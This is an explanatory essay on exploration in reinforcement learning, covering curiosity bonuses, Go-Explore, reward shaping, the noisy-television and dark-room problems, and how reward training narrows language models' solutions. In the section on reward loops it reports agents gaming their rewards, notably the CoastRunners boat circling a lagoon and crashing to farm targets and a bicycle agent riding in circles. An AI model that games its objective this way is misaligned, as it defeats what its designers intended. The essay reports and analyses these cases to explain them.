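| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
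| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. PPO alone no longer scored near zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. These agents trained on about two billion frames. At Salimans and Chen's rate, even random play would find the first key nearly a thousand times in that many frames. An agent without any incentive can therefore get started by luck, but it then stops with much of the game unexplored, while the agent with the bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

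How much the agent discounted future rewards also mattered. Rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. A reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its full value with a discount factor of 0.99 and 74% with a factor of 0.999. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 for the game's own rewards greatly improved the RND agent's scores. This fits the goal-based view, under which the value of exploring depends on how far ahead an agent looks.

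RND did not get the agent to plan ahead. To finish the first level, the player has to get through two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must save two keys by passing up two easier doors that would give points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save keys, and it only rarely found this strategy by chance. Once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that this kept earning a bonus because such dangerous moments stayed rare in the agent's experience.

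### Agents with curiosity and nothing else

Training without the score is a purer test of the drive view. Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus as their only reward. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. That is higher than PPO's average when it trained on the score, but the comparison favors RND because it sets a best score against an average. The RND agents didn't score consistently, because collecting the same objects again soon stopped earning a bonus.

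Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. With learned features, the curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, longer rallies made the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scored points while pursuing novelty. It also learned to stay alive, because losing sent it back to a full wall of bricks that it had seen many times.

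Beating random play is a low bar, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. According to the researchers, game designers may lay out their games to lead a curious player from one challenge to the next, which would make novelty a better guide in games than in most places.

### Novelty within a single game

A bonus that fades over the agent's whole lifetime has a drawback. Once the early rooms are familiar, walking through them earns almost nothing, even when they are the only way to somewhere new. An agent called Never Give Up, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020, adds a second bonus that starts afresh with each game. In simplified form it is

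episodic bonus ≈ 1 / √n,

where n is the number of similar moments earlier in the same game. The agent multiplies this by a factor based on RND, which is larger for things it has rarely seen in its whole lifetime. It therefore has a reason to cross familiar rooms every time it plays, but not to linger in any of them.

Agent57, from the same year, builds on this by training a family of policies that give different weights to novelty and the distant future. It uses a bandit method to choose among them as it learns, and it exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which reported the same milestone at about the same time using a different method, notes that Agent57 was tested on easier, mostly deterministic versions of the games. The stricter version uses "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the player's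 previous action a quarter of the time, so memorising a fixed series of button presses won't work.

### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that agents given bonuses for exploring fail mainly because they don't return to the promising places they have found, and describe two ways this happens.

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a place worth exploring from. Suppose an agent explores the first half of a left-hand corridor, then happens to spend its next thousand games in a right-hand one. It has already used up the exploration bonus near the left-hand entrance, so nothing draws it back, and its policy may no longer contain the route. The rest of the left-hand corridor stays unexplored, a form of lock-in that occurs even though the agent has a drive to explore.

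Derailment happens when an agent's exploratory actions stop it from getting back to a place it has already reached. An agent that takes a random action 5% of the time will complete a 100-step route without a random action in only about 0.6% of attempts. On a route with ropes and skulls, one wrong move can kill the agent.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with both by remembering places and returning to them before it explores:

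1. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, along with the best route to each.
2. It picks one from the archive, favouring those that look promising.
3. It returns there without exploring on the way. In a simulated game it can do this by restoring a saved copy.
4. It explores from there, in the main experiments by taking random actions.
5. It adds any new situations to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better route to the same place.

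The Go-Explore algorithm keeps its archive of visited situations small by shrinking each screen to a coarser picture and grouping similar situations into cells. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares the process to switching on the lights in one room of a house, then in the rooms next to it, and so on.

The search produces good routes but not a policy that can cope when the game changes slightly, so a second phase trains one with a method that Salimans and Chen had developed for learning from a human demonstration. The agent starts just before the end of a successful run, where it needs only a few right actions to succeed, and the starting point moves back as it improves. This replaces an infeasible search with many easy ones, so training time grows with the square of the number of steps instead of doubling with each step. From a single human run worth 71,500 points,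 Salimans and Chen's agent learned to score 74,500, though it averaged about 10,000 with sticky actions. A record of someone else's exploration can therefore replace the agent's own, as Gwern's list of substitutes for curiosity would suggest.

Without human play, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, about four times the previous best under the same conditions, and 6,954 on *Pitfall!*, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing. When the researchers defined cells by the game character's position, room, level and keys, Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human record of 1.2 million.

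The clearest comparison with a curiosity reward came from a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO did not find one reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count bonus, though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and got extra reward for touching the object. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth as much experience. The count-based agent never learned to grasp reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. So an incentive to seek novelty isn't sufficient for a hard problem, and Go-Explore's random actions were enough once the algorithm could start them from the right place.

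Restoring a saved copy is impossible outside a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy, so it needs no saved copies, but the agent must be able to find its own way back.

### How little the bonuses add elsewhere

Researchers had chosen *Montezuma's Revenge* because simple agents failed at it. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the bonuses help beyond that one game. Earlier papers had combined each bonus with a different learner and amount of training. This study added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

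On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with pseudo-count or RND bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy agents. RND is newer but did no better than pseudo-counts. Agents with Pathak's prediction-error bonus barely improved on those without a bonus.

On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, ε-greedy did about as well as every bonus, and on *Gravitar* it did significantly better. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved a few scores and worsened others by roughly as much. Noisy Networks produced the most consistent gains. This method adds learned amounts of random noise to the weights of the agent's network instead of giving a bonus, but it did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

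The researchers tested whether different tuning or longer training would make the bonuses more useful. They had first tuned each method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was customary. When they retuned two of the methods on five easier games, those methods still helped little on games outside that group. Training for a billion frames on the hard games didn't help either. The researchers suggest that stronger learners, rather than better exploration, may account for much of the apparent progress. Several games were considered "hard" because DQN failed at them with ε-greedy exploration, but a better learner using the same exploration didn't fail.

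This is strong evidence against the claim that learning agents generally need a curiosity drive to avoid getting stuck. But agents with and without an exploration bonus can also score the same because both fail. In Burda and colleagues' comparison, PPO found no positive reward on *Pitfall!* with or without RND, which is better evidence that the bonus is weak than that the game doesn't require exploration. On *Venture*, they found a large benefit from RND, while Ali Taïga and colleagues found none. The two studies used different base learners, so how much a bonus helps seems to depend on what the rest of the agent can already do.

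### When greedy choice is enough

Mathematical work on bandit problems shows that an agent may need little or no deliberate exploration when the situations it meets are varied enough. Suppose a clinic has two drugs and has to learn how the effect of each depends on a patient's age. If one drug looks better for the young and the other for the old, a clinic that always prescribes the apparently better drug will still use both and learn about both. Hamsa Bastani, Mohsen Bayati and Khashayar Khosravi proved that in a class of two-option problems like this, this greedy approach learns about as fast as any method can. The result requires enough variety that each option keeps looking best in some cases.

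The other reason is an abundance of options, which Bayati and other colleagues studied. Given 100 levers whose chances of paying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a greedy learner tries each one once, and about 50 pay. It then keeps pulling one of those until the lever fails to pay, which lowers that lever's average below 1, and switches to another that still has a perfect record. On average, about five of the 100 levers would pay 20 times in a row, and the average chance of paying among such levers is about 95%. The learner soon reaches one. Along the way it will have dropped some excellent levers after one unlucky pull. That mistake was ruinous with only two levers, but it hardly matters here because others are nearly as good.

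Many Atari games plausibly resemble the easy cases, since enemies and obstacles keep changing the situation and points come often. The opening room of *Montezuma's Revenge* is harder because every game starts from the same place and almost no sequence of actions earns points.

### Hard-exploration games since 2025

Researchers mostly no longer measure progress by Atari scores, but those studying exploration still use the hardest games. *TopoExplore* (2026) tests a new exploration signal on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, using Go-Explore's cells, and PPO with RND as a baseline. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) reports that drawing the output of RND's target network from a normal distribution makes the bonus more consistent and makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) still includes a count bonus,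 1/√(N + 1), among its examples in a small artificial environment.

Bonuses for learning progress have also become practical enough to try on these games. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that one such bonus reached a non-trivial score on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Never Give Up had earned nothing after 50 million steps, but the researchers had to rebuild it from its description and stopped early because it trains slowly.

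The largest recent gain comes from using novelty to guide a search instead of rewarding the agent for it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue that training a policy to maximise a bonus is wasteful because the bonus keeps changing. Their method runs many copies of a game at once. Each copy plays a short burst, mostly repeating one random action. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score. Scores are often tied at zero for long stretches, so the method usually breaks the tie by RND error, which favours the least familiar screen. If every copy loses a life, they all go back several bursts and try again. A second phase then trains a policy on the best runs by working backwards from the end, as Go-Explore does.

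| Approach | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | Burda and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | Burda and colleagues |
| Pseudo-count bonus, best run | 6,600 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| RND bonus | 8,152 | Burda and colleagues |
| MEME, the successor to Agent57 | 9,429 | Mhammedi and Cohan |
| Go-Explore, no knowledge of the game | 43,791 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
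| Search guided by RND | 196,312 | Mhammedi and Cohan |
| Go-Explore, with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | Ecoffet and colleagues |

These agents had different amounts of training, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the bonus-driven agents and those that return to earlier states is too large to dismiss. Mhammedi and Cohan's method also averaged 101,972 points on *Pitfall!*, almost exactly the score that Go-Explore reached only with knowledge of the game. On three simulated robot-hand tasks, the method's final policies succeeded 95% to 100% of the time using only images, though it received some extra reward for touching the right object during the search.

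When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the measure of novelty, the search on *Montezuma's Revenge* failed. The agent therefore still needed something to direct it towards unfamiliar states, but not a reward for reaching them. The final policy was trained only on the game's own score. Like Go-Explore, the method has to restore earlier states, which is often impractical for a physical robot. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that this would be easy for a language model, which only needs to return to an earlier version of the text.

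## When the objective itself rewards repetition

The RND agent that kept jumping over a moving skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* was probably still earning a bonus for each jump. If so, it was in a reward loop, which an agent enters only after exploring enough to find the rewarded behaviour. Further exploration will end the loop only if the agent finds a behaviour that earns more reward.

### A boat and a bicycle

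The best-known case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers trained the agent on this score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

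The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit each one just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

Judged by that score, the agent wasn't stuck. It had found a better option than the one its designers intended, in a part of the map where a player trying to win the race would have no reason to go, and it exploited that option much as the superintelligence exploited its best cheesecake. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many racing games so that the agent infers the usual goal of such games. These proposals all change the agent's objective without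 adding more exploration.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the paper's account of the result: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

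Suppose an agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gains 40 points per lap. After 25 laps it has earned as much as it would by riding a kilometre straight towards the goal, but it is back where it started.

However, riding straight to the goal earns this reward faster than circling. The agent gains about a third of a point per metre when it circles and a whole point when it rides straight, so an agent that strongly prefers earlier rewards should head for the goal. Circling yields more reward only if it can continue long after a straight ride would have ended. The agent may have settled on circles partly because they were easier to learn, in which case its behaviour combined a reward loop with lock-in.

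### Bonuses that cancel around a circuit

When rewards are sparse, it is sensible to add smaller ones for progress toward the goal. This is called shaping, a term from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. If the trainer kept rewarding the first step, the dog could keep earning rewards by running in and out of the closet.

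Klassen's lecture takes its title from the paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back.

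A small circuit shows the difference. A bicycle rides from A to B to C, where it can either enter the goal or turn back to A. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that entering the goal gives 100 and ends the ride. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). One designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards C. Another sets Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6.

| Move | Task reward | Naive progress bonus | Potential-based bonus |
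|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Sum over one lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |
| Lap total including task reward | | +3 | −3 |

With the naive bonus, riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 100 = 104, while riding 35 laps earns 105, and the agent can keep going. A bigger reward at the goal would only increase the number of laps needed to beat it. With the potential-based bonus, each lap loses 3, the same as with no bonus, because the agent loses on the way to A all the bonus it gained on the way to C.

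The potentials would cancel whatever their values. With no discounting, the bonuses for one lap are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0,

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens on a closed circuit of any length. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted bonuses over an endless ride add up to −Φ(starting state). This total depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does afterwards, so the bonus can't make one course of action better than another.

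By the theorem, a bonus of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen adds that policies close to the best also stay close to it. The undiscounted version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, which rules out circling forever, though the bonuses on each lap would cancel anyway. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward can make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

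Discounting can hide the danger of a naive bonus. In the bicycle example, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.99 still does best by riding straight to the goal, while one with a higher factor does better by circling forever. Looking further ahead made agents explore more in earlier examples, but here it makes the loop more attractive.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent may still fail to find it. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The car gets −1 per step, for up to 200 steps. When the researchers added a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car climbed higher early in training but then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it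 would end the bonuses. Using the same distance as a potential removed both the loop and the benefit. They suggest that the car was discouraged by the negative bonuses it got for rolling back down, which it has to do to build up speed.

The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's original task reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and says these points changed the best policy from racing to circling. This is right if there was also a separate reward for finishing the race. But if the game's score was the whole objective, there was no better policy for potential-based shaping to preserve.

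If the designers had rewarded finishing the race, they could also have rewarded hitting targets without encouraging loops by setting the potential to the number of targets currently knocked down. The boat would gain a point for hitting a target and lose it when the target reappeared, so waiting in the lagoon for more targets would earn nothing overall.

### The noisy television

A curiosity bonus is also an objective, and an agent can get stuck in a loop pursuing it. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction error could keep earning the bonus by endlessly tossing a coin, whose outcome it can't predict. Researchers usually use a noisy television as the example of such a source of randomness.

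Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, and a new corridor gives an error of 1 on the first visit and half the previous error on each later visit. However often the agent returns, its total reward from the corridor can't exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A television showing random static gives an error of 0.5 every time the agent looks at it, so four looks give a reward of 2, and the total keeps growing with each further look. Burda and colleagues point out that such an agent will seek out the most random events it can find, and that an agent whose model is too simple for its surroundings can have the same problem even in a world with no randomness.

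They had not seen this happen in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the furthest room. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents with an added bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

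The television slowed the agents but didn't always trap them. In this experiment, the curiosity bonus competed with a task reward, and an agent driven only by curiosity would have had less reason to leave. The result also shows how much the drive view depends on the details of the drive, since the same bonus that made the maze solvable made it much harder to solve once there was something random to look at.

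Noise that the agent can trigger itself is especially hard to handle. *CIG* (2026) describes tests in which one action fills part of the picture with new random content. The agent controls when the content changes but not what appears, so it can earn an unlimited bonus for prediction error by repeating that action and ignoring the task.

### How well do the cures work?

The standard solution is to reward learning progress instead of prediction error, so the agent gets no reward for watching the television once its predictions stop improving. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from rewarding what surprises an agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. This fully solves the problem in theory, but recent tests show that progress is difficult to measure.

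*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several bonuses in an environment made up of predictable and random cells. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely. One rewarded for how much each update reduced its error did better, but on average it ended up with a worse model of the environment than an agent that explored at random. The update-based bonus can reward an agent for getting better at predicting the particular burst of static it has just trained on, even though this won't help it predict the next burst. The paper's own method, which rewards improvement in cumulative error, reached a given level of accuracy more than 21,000 steps sooner than the update-based bonus. The paper states that the update-based bonus is not generally worse than random exploration.

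RND failed the same tests, despite its protection against random events in a game. That protection works when the events lead to familiar screens. If a television shows a new random picture every time, each picture is unfamiliar, so RND keeps receiving the bonus.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* estimates progress differently. One network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been, on average, before its latest update. The bonus is

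expected error before the update − actual error after it.

Averaging matters because one burst of static may be easier to predict than another by luck, and these small differences cancel out over time.

Hou, An and Du, who developed this method, tested it on a version of Mountain Car with no built-in reward for progress. An extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited.

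| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, by the new method | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Pathak's prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Pathak's bonus was supposed to ignore whatever the agent could not affect, but it did badly here, plausibly because the agent's own action set off the noise. The learning-progress bonus lost the least performance when noise was added, but it was well behind two of the others without noise, so protection from noise seems to reduce performance where there is none. Even with noise, its lead over the disagreement bonus was small compared with the variation among its five runs.

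A similar pattern appeared in a three-room maze where the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In Atari games with the same kind of noise, a rival method that had been the best at *Space Invaders* lost its entire score, while the learning-progress agent lost 3.9%.

An agent can also avoid the television if it has no novelty bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that learns to reach one specified goal and explores on the way without such a bonus. Adding a noisy television lowered its success rate by about 8%, compared with about 11% for an agent that combined PPO with RND. But the RND agent stayed two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of all states, compared with 36% for the goal-directed agent, but many of the states it visited differed only in what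 the television was showing.

### The dark room

If an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a television, an agent that avoids surprise might be expected to get stuck in front of a blank wall. This is called the dark-room problem, and it started as an objection to a theory about brains. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things act to minimise surprise, or strictly speaking a quantity called free energy that is never smaller than surprise. Surprise here has a technical meaning,

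surprise = −log₂ p(observation),

where p is the probability that the agent's model gives to what it observes. Nothing is easier to predict than an empty, silent, dark room. Critics asked why animals don't find one and stay in it.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that things are surprising only relative to a model, and that evolution has given each animal a model that predicts the life its kind normally leads. A creature adapted to caves would find a dark room unsurprising and could stay there. A person expects light, food and company, so they would find the room surprising, and more so as they got hungry.

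For instance, if a model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any moment and light 99%, the surprise is about 6.6 bits for each moment in the dark and 0.014 bits for each moment in the light. An agent that minimised surprise according to this model would leave the dark room.

The reply works only if experience can't change the expectation of light. An ordinary learner that sat in the dark for a month would come to expect darkness, and its surprise would fall towards zero. Minimising −log₂ p is the same as maximising log₂ p, so a fixed expectation of light has the same effect on behaviour as a reward for being in the light. The reply therefore amounts to saying, in terms of prediction, that animals want things other than predictability.

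The philosopher Colin Klein makes a related criticism in *What do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018). He considers the dark-room problem serious because it shows how hard it is to explain motivation by prediction alone. He argues that solutions that describe actual brain mechanisms either fail to account for the evidence or require too much computation, and that Friston's general principle avoids these problems only by becoming a highly idealised model.

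Later versions of Friston's theory have a second answer, which is to judge a plan by its expected free energy. This formula has a separate term for how much the agent expects to learn, so the agent leaves the room to find out what is outside. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), by Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, argues that this term does not follow from minimising free energy over time, and that the most natural way of extending the principle into the future discourages exploration. If this is right, the theory gets its agents out of the dark room by adding something very like a curiosity drive.

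Lidayan and colleagues discuss a practical version of this problem in agents that earn a bonus for avoiding surprise. The bonus is useful in dangerous environments, where unpredictable events tend to be harmful, but in safe ones such agents have ended up staring at a wall. The 2012 reply would lead us to expect this, since nobody had given these agents a fixed expectation of more eventful surroundings.

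### Bonuses that run out

A bonus can safely guide an agent early in learning if the agent cannot keep collecting it forever. A potential prevents this by taking the bonus back when the agent returns to where it started, which made it useless to the car in the valley. Lidayan and colleagues solved this problem by making the potential depend on the agent's whole history instead of only its present state. They set it to the greatest distance from the bottom of the valley that the car had reached, smoothed over time. The car then lost nothing by rolling back down and gained nothing by climbing to the same height again. It learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus, and it did not learn to avoid the flag.

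The paper proves that this works for any potential that never falls and has an upper limit. Eventually most of the possible increase has been used up, and what remains is too small to make a noticeably worse policy look better. Until then, the bonus can influence the agent strongly, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that lasts.

The same researchers compared this kind of bonus with a more familiar one on a problem with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, worth 10 a pull. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did with random exploration alone, then settled on the right one. Another agent got a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. It identified the right lever but got stuck in a loop of switching between it and the others, because pulling ten different levers in a row earned more than twice as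 much per pull as the reward it gave up.

A smaller weight would have let that agent settle, and the weight also matters for the agent watching television. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant error of 0.5 is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 if the agent watches forever. A goal 100 steps away that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task is worth about 0.37 now. If the agent earns no bonus on the way, the designer would have to give the curiosity bonus less than about 0.007 of the task reward's weight to make the agent walk to the goal. A bonus that small may do little to help an agent that has never found the goal.

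Letting the exploration bonus fade removes much of this conflict, because the bonus can be large at first and negligible later. The count bonuses that agents used on Atari games shrink with every visit to the same place. But this depends on the agent recognising places it has already visited. An agent that counts each burst of television static as a new place will keep receiving the bonus for watching it.

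## How reward training narrows what language models try

The boat circled its lagoon because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. When designers reward a language model for correct answers, they are rewarding what they want, but this training can still leave the model trying fewer approaches than before.

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. In the simplest version, they start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

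A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others in its group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a solution with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 out of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

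This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. The DAPO system discards groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong and draws new problems until it has a full batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this steers training towards problems of medium difficulty and may limit progress at the edge of the model's ability.

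### Why early successes crowd out alternatives

When a model knows two correct methods, reward training tends to favour the one it already uses more. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the reason for a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each option. The model turns these scores into probabilities, and one training step changes each score by

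step size × the option's probability × its advantage.

Suppose a model uses one correct method with probability 0.60, another correct method with probability 0.05, and a wrong method with probability 0.35. The average reward is 0.65, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.35 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). With a step size of 1, the common method's score rises by 0.21 and the rare one's by 0.0175.

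| Method | Before | After one step | After a step that only penalises the wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.646 |
| Rare and correct | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Wrong | 0.350 | 0.261 | 0.300 |

The rare method always works, but it becomes less likely because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and the common method gained more. Random sampling makes this worse. A method with a 5% chance of being sampled is missing from a group of 16 solutions 44% of the time, and then it can only become less likely relative to the correct solutions that did appear. *AGPO* (2026) makes the same point about correct solutions the model hasn't yet tried.

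In the last column, the model learns only from its failures, and the two correct methods keep their original odds of 12 to 1. *AGPO* describes this kind of advantage in learning from wrong answers, but notes that training on them alone has limitations.

### One try or many

Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

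1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 0.01 probability of solving each problem in a set on a single try. Training raises that probability to 0.9 for half of the problems and lowers it to 0 for the rest.

| Tries (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but the base model is better for one who can sample 256 answers and recognise a right one. The base model is also a better starting point for further training, since it still occasionally solves the problems that the trained model has stopped solving.

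Jiang and colleagues' ordinarily trained agents showed a similar pattern, gaining little from extra attempts. They solved 44% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. If the puzzles had been equally hard and the attempts independent, they would have solved about 80%, though differences in difficulty explain part of that gap.

### Entropy collapse

As a model concentrates on fewer solutions, its policy entropy falls. Cui and colleagues measured this in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, and the last two-thirds of training added little.

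They also found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R on held-out problems:

R = b − a × e^H.

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data, and H is the average entropy per token, measured with natural logarithms. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, performance would be 0.16 at an entropy of 1, 0.37 at 0.5, and 0.50 at zero. It could not rise above 0.50 because entropy can't fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

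The fit doesn't show that a model must give up entropy to improve. Entropy and performance both change during training, so they would follow a smooth curve together even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from outside the model found different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. It also links entropy collapse to poor calibration, where the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

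So the predicted ceiling seems to apply to one common way of training rather than to reward training in general. Cui and colleagues likewise argue that the ceiling isn't intrinsic to reinforcement learning.

### Does the training extend what a model can do?

A stronger claim is that reward training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while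 the share solved at least once in 256 tries steadily fell.

With so many tries, a model might reach a right answer by luck despite faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming results are even harder to explain by luck, because the code has to pass every test.

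The researchers also found that the base model could solve nearly every competition exam problem that the trained model could. The trained model's solutions were ones the base model was already likely to write, although that comparison used only two problems. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given many attempts.

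Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Adding randomness after training apparently can't bring back approaches the model has lost.

Later work supports the finding of narrowing but disputes the claim that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The model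 may have solved some of these training problems in later tries, giving it the successes it needed to learn.

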